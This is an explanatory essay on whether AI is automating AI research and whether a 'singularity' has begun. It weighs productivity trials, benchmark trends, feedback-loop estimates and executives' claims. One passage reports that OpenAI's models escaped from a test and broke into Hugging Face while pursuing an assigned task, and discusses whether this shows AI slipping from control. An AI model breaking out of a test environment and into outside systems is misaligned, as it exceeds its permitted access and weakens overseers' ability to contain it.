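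These results matter for Cotra's 25 per cent test, which measures progress on benchmarks. If AI can raise almost any fixed score but can't tell which scores are worth raising, a company might fire its technical staff and still see its benchmark results improve for some time. It could pass the test even as its research became less and less useful.

Favaro and Clark think judgement may matter less than it seems. They argue that great ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if AI never learns to choose good problems, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to AI. This is a good argument that AI can transform research before it works alone, but it doesn't show that adequacy is any closer, because people would still have to choose the problems.

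### Why more data may not settle it

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research with participants from AI companies, government, universities and other groups. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that those with strong opinions mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. In some of these pictures, automation became a self-sustaining loop, a loop that fizzled out, or a process held back by tasks that AI never learned. In another, AI took over existing tasks, but further progress kept requiring new kinds of work that only people could do.

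Cotra's milestones would turn out differently in these futures. If the loop fizzles out, AI might reach supremacy in research that is hardly advancing. If AI never learns some essential tasks, it might never reach adequacy, however much it speeds up the rest. If new work for people keeps appearing, AI could do everything on Epoch AI's 2026 list and still make no progress without people, because the list would not include the new work that mattered.

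Each camp can also explain away evidence for the other's view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI masters a new task, those who expect fast progress think it will help automate the next one, while those who expect slow progress suspect the task was one of the easy ones.

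The participants still wanted better data. They ranked the tasks of AI research roughly by difficulty: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Kirgis and colleagues have since begun to test how well AI comes up with ideas, but experts need days to grade each test.

Spending is easier to track, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. That share could rise because AI is replacing people, but also because experiments have become more expensive. It wouldn't show how much the research still depends on the remaining staff, just as pilots can be a small part of an airline's costs even though its planes can't fly without them.

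Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long AI takes to get from each level of difficulty to the next, since there may be little sign of progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before full automation. They also suggest watching whether researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, in which case people may remain essential even after AI has taken over everything they do today.

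## How much faster research goes with AI

AI can help people work faster long before it can do without them. "How much faster" may refer to one researcher's work, to the progress of a whole laboratory or field, or to the effect of each improvement in AI on the next, and people often confuse these. If everyone in a laboratory works four times as fast but has to queue for computers, the laboratory may advance only slightly faster. If the laboratory's pace doubles and then stays the same, its progress is faster but no longer accelerating. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if each gain makes the next one larger, and a large gain in a researcher's speed or a laboratory's pace is not enough to show that.

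### One person's work

The best-known measurement of how AI affects the speed of individual work is now out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list their upcoming tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, so they believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

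METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to shorten tasks, by 18 per cent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for the new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

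Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and 18 hours on each of the other two. It would save 22 per cent of the time across all ten, but if the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 per cent.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's opinions. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and 3 times as fast.

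The gain in speed can differ from the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on important experiments. With AI, she spends 30 hours on experiments and 10 on charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is working three times as fast. But if an hour of making charts by hand is only a fifth as valuable as an hour of experiments, her week's work is as valuable as 48 hours of experiments, or 1.2 times as valuable as before.

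Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Looking back, the median respondent also estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when the earlier trial was finding a slowdown, although the two groups did different kinds of work.

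Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain, of about four times, in a Slack poll of 130 people. The result appears in the company's system card for Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would take without AI, which is the mistake in the charts example. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

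### The pace of a laboratory

Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in the company's AI development. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that internal measures don't show one and that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. In July, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI either.

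Anthropic reports that outside testers of Opus 5.5 agreed with its conclusion. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and examined whether using it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR's evidence came mainly from difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. Such tasks can show what a model might contribute to research, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the company's research has gone.

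Even if AI makes each researcher four times as productive, a laboratory's total research effort may less than double. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If a 1 per cent gain in their productivity therefore raises total research effort by a third of a per cent, a fourfold gain raises it by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Researchers would have to become eight times as productive to double the total. The true figure could be higher if AI also helps them choose better experiments, or lower if they can't make up for a shortage of computing power.

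Anthropic's criterion leaves some room for judgement, because the pace of development has no agreed unit and it isn't clear how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained. Showing that AI caused the acceleration is even harder, because laboratories have also been adding staff and computers.

### The trend in capability

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal of an acceleration. By that standard, AI progress has already accelerated. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's capability. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before.

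That is nearly a doubling, and it has lasted for more than two years. But it began in 2024, well before AI could do much research. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code, its programming agent, until February 2025. A faster trend alone doesn't meet Anthropic's criterion, which also requires AI to be the cause.

Scores haven't clearly started rising faster again since then. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the difference between 15 and 16 points a year is far too small to suggest another acceleration.

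The trend is slightly different for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index, whose scores may not be comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 improved by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend line, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about a point above the line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 scored 162.1, which made it the first Opus model on the higher line that began with Mythos. So the jump wasn't confined to one model, but a one-time jump that carries over to later models doesn't mean the trend has become steeper.

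Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year. Together these would raise the ECI by about 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the actual trend. Ordinary growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency is therefore enough to explain the recent scores, without AI speeding up research.

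If AI had doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold. The index would then gain about 7 more points a year, which would raise the overall trend by less than half. That change should be visible within a year or two, unless the growth of training compute had slowed sharply at the same time. To double the overall trend through better algorithms alone, AI would have to roughly triple the speed of algorithmic progress.

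The calculation is uncertain because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. The index also measures the finished models, not the work that went into them. Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That seems too strong, since a large enough acceleration would eventually show up in the models. But a modest one would be hard to separate from the effects of more staff and computers.

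Todd suggests another outside clue, the price of computing. If algorithms improved quickly while the supply of chips grew slowly, each chip would become more useful and people would pay more for it. He thinks prices might be rising for this reason, but growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise them.

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) about a much larger change, a tripling of the growth rate of effective compute by 2029. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave this tripling a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. It would mean gains of roughly 45 points a year on the ECI.

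### Does each gain make the next one larger?

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Gary Marcus objects that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. He is right that faster coding doesn't prove there is a self-sustaining loop, but such a loop could still exist under human control.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop with public data. They rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that it multiplies three numbers:

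- **The return to research.** This is Eth and Davidson's r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, here counting computers as well as people. They assume that each triples every year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms.** On the ECI this is 6.5, as above, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **The response of research effort to capability.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Call it x.

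Acceleration is self-sustaining if

1 × 6.5 × x > 1,

so x has to be above 0.154. In other words, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured x directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI. If AI's help grew from nothing to a factor of four over those 16 points, then

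x = ln 4/16 = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent a point. The strength of the loop is 6.5 × 0.087, or about 0.56, well below 1.

To reach 1, AI would have had to multiply research effort by e^(16/6.5), or about 11.7. With the threshold rounded to 15 per cent, the factor is 11.0. So the staff would have needed to report an 11- to 12-fold gain across all of research over those 16 points.

This is because algorithms would have had to become 11.7 times as efficient to add 16 points on their own. With a return to research of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. AI's fourfold contribution covers only part of that growth, so people and computers have to supply the rest.

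If a loop strength of 0.56 stayed constant while outside inputs kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without the feedback. A strength of 0.5 would double the rate of improvement in the long run, so a laboratory could make algorithmic progress twice as fast because of AI and still be only halfway to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

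### How firm is the estimate?

Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link between more capable AI and faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the strength of the loop.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.56 |
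| AI's help is twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research inputs | 0.19 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, not threefold | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

The last row matters most because Cunningham and colleagues cite a published estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency across all the methods used to build a model. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the loop is already self-sustaining. But the original estimate also uses the fourfold gain from AI, which is probably too generous. With tenfold growth in efficiency and a twofold gain from AI, the loop's strength is 0.59. The evidence therefore favours a loop below the threshold, though not by a very reassuring margin.

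The 6.5 is uncertain too. It rests on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, but some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If AI invents methods that help only at a scale nobody can yet afford, the models won't improve much until companies get more computers.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate x, without asking people how productive they feel. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a measure of the value of better AI relative to more AI. Older data put this measure at about 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers.

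The resulting threshold is surprisingly high. If the measure is 0.3, a company would have to spend about 51 per cent of its research budget on running AI before x reached 0.154. If it is 0.15, even spending the entire budget on running AI wouldn't quite be enough. The exact percentages are unreliable, because the estimates combine two studies of older models and assume that companies divide their budgets efficiently. But if they are roughly right, a company that spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI has a loop strength of only 0.1 to 0.2.

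### Is the loop getting stronger?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets the evidence from 2026 as showing that AI has become more capable but is not improving any faster. The ECI supports this interpretation, since models score far higher than they did a year ago but scores are rising at about the same speed as before.

This is good evidence against a strong acceleration so far, but it doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. If problems are getting harder, progress might have slowed without AI, and AI's contribution could be growing even though the trend is steady. Any effect would also show up late, because a model released in September depends partly on research that people did months earlier with weaker AI. On the other hand, AI companies have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year. If progress only holds steady while inputs grow that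 fast, it is far from being able to accelerate without that growth.

The 9 per cent figure is an average over 16 points, so it can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI's help grew only from 1 to 1.5 times over the first ten points, then from 1.5 to 4 times over the last six. The gain would be about 4 per cent a point at first and 16 per cent more recently. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the loop would already have crossed the threshold.

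Cunningham and colleagues think x has probably been rising. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 hardly affected research because both models were nearly useless for it, while the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had a much larger effect. Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that x has been rising. Claude leads a growing share of the company's research, and on a test of judgement at points where researchers took a wrong turn, Mythos Preview scored 64 per cent, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

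OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find AI much more useful than before. But OpenAI's statement leaves the starting share unclear. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and only the second would bring the company near the spending threshold above. The extra AI work also counts as research effort, so if algorithms don't improve faster in response, the return to research falls.

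The answers to METR's survey don't suggest that the loop is strengthening. The median respondent put AI's benefit at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, the benefit grows by about 3 per cent per point in the first year and 1.5 per cent in the second, so the implied strength of the loop falls from about 0.2 to 0.1. But most respondents don't work at leading AI laboratories, and people are probably even less reliable at forecasting their own productivity than at estimating it.

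There is strong evidence that AI is becoming more useful to researchers, but only weak evidence that each gain already produces a larger one. As AI becomes more useful, it could push the loop past 1, but a shortage of computers could prevent that, as could running out of the improvements that AI finds easiest.

### Measurements that would decide it

AI companies already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Researchers could then calculate the return to research from the growth of efficiency and of price-adjusted research spending, and use the share spent on running AI to help estimate x.

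Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which overlap. One is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. This tracks progress directly, but the computing power needed to score 50 per cent might fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75 per cent. The metric also doesn't show whether AI, people or better data caused the fall. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest using it alongside records of how researchers spend their time and how companies use their computers. If efficiency started growing faster as researchers moved from writing code to checking AI's work, AI would be a more likely cause than if their work hadn't changed.

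Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report it confidentially to governments, which might publish industry-wide totals. These totals would show the overall trend, though they could hide one laboratory's lead over the others.

Better surveys would be cheaper. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking individuals about their speed, and returning to the same people later to check their forecasts. It also suggests offering people money to give up AI for a month and enforcing the deal for some of them, so that they think harder about what AI is worth. To find out whether computing power is the bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues would ask managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

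Experiments would be more convincing. Chan and colleagues want trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together on the same research tasks. These would show how much each contributes now, but not how much more research a better model makes possible, which is what x measures. To measure that, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability.

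A company could run such a trial by giving some teams its latest model and others an older one. Models one point apart would be too similar, because the trial would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent gain, and the confidence interval for the new recruits in METR's second trial was 24 percentage points wide. With models five points apart, the two possible gains would be about 1.5 times and about 2.2 times, which would be much easier to tell apart.

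The company would have to judge the teams by how much they improved its algorithms, not by how many tasks they finished. It would also have to let each team run its own experiments long enough to find out which ideas worked. If it repeated the trial with each new generation of models, it could see whether x was approaching the threshold before the effect became obvious in the models.

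## Claims that the singularity has already begun

In 2025 and 2026, several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun, although nobody had directly measured the strength of the loop. Their announcements sound similar but imply different definitions, and at least one executive seems to have used two.

### What the executives said

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant that superintelligence was close, not that it already existed. As evidence, he said that AI already let people produce much more, and that some scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before. He also expected existing tools to help researchers build better AI, which he called "larval" self-improvement to distinguish it from an AI updating its own code without people. His definition is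 based on how useful AI is, but it doesn't specify how useful AI has to be.

Altman described progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so its shape is no reason to put the start of the singularity in 2025 instead of 1925. If technology doubles every ten years, for example, people in any decade can expect as much progress in the next ten years as in all of history before them.

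On a podcast in July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), he added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch, not very seriously. The statement is compatible with his earlier remark about the event horizon if he takes the black-hole metaphor literally, since a traveller crosses the event horizon before reaching the centre. It isn't clear what he thinks AI reached between the two dates.

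Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity". Soon afterwards he said his reason was that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Chess programs and pocket calculators were already superhuman at a few things decades earlier.

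On 22 November, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived and again welcomed people to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). His January claim was ten months early if the singularity starts with superintelligence, but if AI only has to be superhuman at many things, the singularity had already begun before the November announcement.

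Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude. Raj (2026) notes in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof. If correct, it would be very strong evidence of how capable AI has become at mathematics. It would be weaker evidence about other fields, and wouldn't show how fast AI is improving.

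Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In May 2026, he said that people looking back would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (quoted in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*). Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* takes him to mean that its early stages have begun. But the phrase could also mean that the singularity is still ahead, and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hassabis called current progress with AI agents a dress rehearsal.

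Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said "The singularity is here" in a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October 2026, and published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which doesn't specify a starting point.

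Clark's evidence included AI's solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI that operates laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. These examples show that AI can contribute to science, but his definition requires science as a whole to go much faster, and he expected that speed-up "in the coming years". His evidence therefore better supports a forecast that the singularity will begin than his claim that it already has.

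The payments company Stripe gave the most exact date. Primack and Lawler (2026) obtained a letter of 19 August in which the company told investors that the singularity began on 1 January, and reported it in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. According to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, Stripe admitted in the letter that the word was vague and justified the date partly by a sharp rise in the creation of new firms. The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) reports that Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, had already opened a speech on 29 April by calling that day "day 119 of the singularity".

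Stripe did provide figures. Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, and that sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year. The median new customer also earned 50 per cent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. In American data, the number of one-person firms has risen by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat.

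This fits the idea that AI lets one person do work that used to take several. But 88 per cent of the companies on Forbes' list of 50 leading AI firms use Stripe, so Stripe's growth probably exaggerates what is happening elsewhere. A one-person firm may also add very little to economic output.

All these speakers have a commercial interest in their claims. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark work for companies that develop AI, and Anthropic's shares began trading a month after Clark's lecture. Stripe used its letter to defend staying private, and on the same day confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, which connects businesses to AI models, for more than $8 billion, according to Primack and Lawler. Because executives might make such claims whether or not they were true, the claims by themselves are weak evidence. Their examples and figures still need to be addressed, and the size of the OpenRouter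 purchase suggests that Stripe believes what it wrote.

People with similar interests also say different things. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, yet he has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. In September, six weeks after Altman said that the singularity had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it wouldn't be long before models could improve themselves without human intervention, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports.

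### What the critics' objections show

Riemer and Peter (2026), two professors at the University of Sydney, give the most detailed reply to Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They say the singularity has a precise meaning, which Vinge defined in 1993 as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, and progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In their view, today's AI neither exceeds human intelligence nor improves itself.

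Riemer and Peter are right that Vinge required superhuman intelligence and expected old ways of forecasting to fail, but his essay is looser than their account of it. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence enhance people. He treated "the creation of still more intelligent entities" as a likely result of faster progress, not a condition for the singularity, and those entities could be separate successors to the intelligence that created them.

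The difference matters because their first objection is that a model can't change its own weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models learned nothing from the experience because their weights didn't change. Making a better model takes another training run, which people have to start.

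That refutes the claim that current models rewrite themselves. But a model with fixed weights could still design a better successor, which is what Good's machine was supposed to do. An engineer can likewise design a better computer without rewiring his own brain. Riemer and Peter accept that AI already produces training data and writes code for the systems around the model. Their objection therefore doesn't refute a usefulness definition, which allows people to start every training run as long as AI speeds up progress enough.

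They also object to the word "surpass". AI is far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that any child can do, so they think there is "no single ladder" on which to compare the two. A definition based on surpassing humans doesn't need a single scale if it compares AI and people on each task separately. AI that was better at every task would surpass people however the tasks were weighted. At present each is better at some tasks, so whether AI surpasses people overall depends on the weights.

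So the objection shows that today's AI doesn't surpass people in the strictest sense, but it leaves open whether another AI could. If Riemer and Peter were right that the comparison is meaningless, that would count against their own definition of the singularity, which depends on it, but wouldn't affect a definition based on usefulness.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a different objection, by Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson said that a singularity would involve AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a good answer to the author James Barrat, who told Business Insider that the attack showed AI had "slipped from our control".

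But Jackson's conditions require more than surpassing humans, because the AI must also be independent. An AI could be better than people at every task while doing only what they asked. People could also give AI a single goal, such as making training cheaper, and research could accelerate for years. An AI's ability to sustain itself without people would be close to Cotra's test of whether AI could survive if everyone died.

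Shivam collects replies from other researchers. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville rejected the usefulness definition without giving a reason, saying, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell of Berkeley doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, because Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a fair challenge to anyone who dates the singularity from when AI does much of the research, but it doesn't contradict Altman's 2025 essay, in which much weaker help from AI was enough for the singularity to have begun.

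Yann LeCun replied to Musk's November post that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI has surpassed people at everything, but very little research involves driving, so this limitation doesn't show that AI can't speed research up.

The most important evidence against the claims comes from a September paper on an intelligence explosion, in which Chan and colleagues judged that AI's help hadn't yet reached the threshold. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki and Clark. A month later, Clark told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. His two positions are consistent because he had defined the singularity by the speed of science, which can increase before the loop can sustain the acceleration.

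Newer evidence supports his view. The Business Times' opinion column *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that in early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year before. The column attributes the change to AI's growing help with research and says that extra training compute couldn't explain it. Earlier, in September, Anthropic had reported that its own measures didn't show a twofold acceleration.

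If METR's estimate holds up, it is the best support so far for dating the start of the singularity to 2026 under a usefulness definition with a threshold of about two. But the estimate covers only one company, and a doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop can sustain an acceleration.

### Is the quarrel only about a word?

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a test for such disputes. Both sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. If they don't, they were arguing only about the word.

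Much of the disagreement between Altman and his Sydney critics is about the word "singularity". Both sides say that AI is impressive, is improving and helps make better AI, but that it doesn't yet rewrite itself without people. Musk and LeCun could similarly agree that AI is superhuman at some things and worse than a teenager at others. At least three factual disagreements remain, all mainly about what happens next.

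One question is whether models with fixed weights can improve quickly enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that AI shows only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because it can't keep learning from experience. He compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at the job. If models can learn only through new training runs, each cycle of self-improvement takes at least as long as training a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time and treats it as pivotal to how explosive growth can become.

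Release dates give a rough idea of how the generation time is changing. By Shivam's count, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released its next leading model 186 days later, and the following one after only 73 more. Each gap was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many later releases would have fitted into the next seven weeks. Instead, the average gap in 2026 has been roughly 60 days. Companies choose release dates partly for marketing, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the generation time isn't approaching zero.

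The second disagreement is about what AI still lacks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in November that the remaining gaps are now in specialised knowledge, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than intelligence. LeCun's comparison with the 17-year-old suggests that AI still lacks an efficient way of learning. If Wang is right, better data and tools should soon make current kinds of AI good at driving and household work, whereas LeCun's view implies that this will need a new method.

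The third is whether each gain in AI will make the next one larger, even without more staff and computers. Someone can believe that AI has doubled the speed of research and still expect progress to level off, so people who agree that the singularity has begun could disagree about this.

The dispute over whether the singularity has already begun is therefore largely about what the word means, though there is real disagreement about where AI is heading. Gary Marcus complained that the executives hadn't defined the term. The complaint is fair in Musk's case, but Clark did define it, which lets readers see that his evidence doesn't meet his own definition.

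Disputes over what "singularity" means can still matter because people react to the word. An investor who reads Stripe's claim that the singularity has begun may imagine machines beyond human control, although Stripe mostly meant that people were starting more companies.

### Recognising a start or dating it later

Vinge expected the event that set off the singularity to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Bostrom compared the present to crossing a black hole's horizon unnoticed. Such a point of no return is especially hard to recognise because one has to know that every way back has closed.

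How soon people could recognise the start of a singularity depends on the definition. If it requires AI to beat people at a fixed list of tasks, testers could confirm the start within weeks, but if it requires faster progress, they need enough data from before and after the change to show that the trend has changed. Collison announced the January date almost four months afterwards, which is very quick for a claim about long-term trends.

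Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began. Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures in the 1880s popularized the term in English, dated its start to 1760. John Nef found an earlier industrial revolution in England between 1540 and 1640, and Walt Rostow placed the British economy's "take-off" between 1783 and 1802. They looked at different evidence, including machines, coal and investment, much as people now look at benchmarks, research and company formation to judge whether the singularity has begun.

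Better data have also lowered estimates of British growth in the late eighteenth century. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output grew by about 2.1 per cent a year from 1780 to 1801. Nicholas Crafts later reduced this to about 1.3 per cent, compared with about 0.7 per cent in the previous twenty years, and estimated that growth didn't reach 2 per cent until after 1801. On his figures, the change is too gradual to have an obvious first year.

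People at the time could hardly have noticed the faster growth. After twenty years of growing at 1.3 per cent instead of 0.7, an economy is only about 13 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and nobody was compiling national output figures. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* sixteen years after Toynbee's starting date and still thought that a country's soil, climate and situation limited its wealth.

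The comparison supports Hassabis's idea that people will date the singularity by looking back, and it shows that a transition can be real even if nobody can agree on exactly when it began. A dispute over a few decades does little harm when the event is two centuries old. But if AI research could go from twice to ten times its old speed in a year or two, people would need to know much sooner that the transition had begun.

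### Forecasts and triggers

Forecasts of the singularity can't be compared until the forecasters say what they expect to happen. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 and Altman to 2026, but they could expect exactly the same future, because Kurzweil's date was for machines a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence and Altman's wasn't.

In November, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, moved its dates five months earlier, citing METR's finding as its biggest new piece of evidence. It now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the update under a title that also dates the intelligence explosion to 2027. So even people who take the recent acceleration seriously can still put the explosion in the future. Their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is also easier to check than a forecast of "the singularity",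 because it is about a specific capability.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research begins to compound faster than institutions can follow. A government that agreed would have to choose a precise measurement to trigger the slowdown, and allow time to confirm the measurement and act on it.

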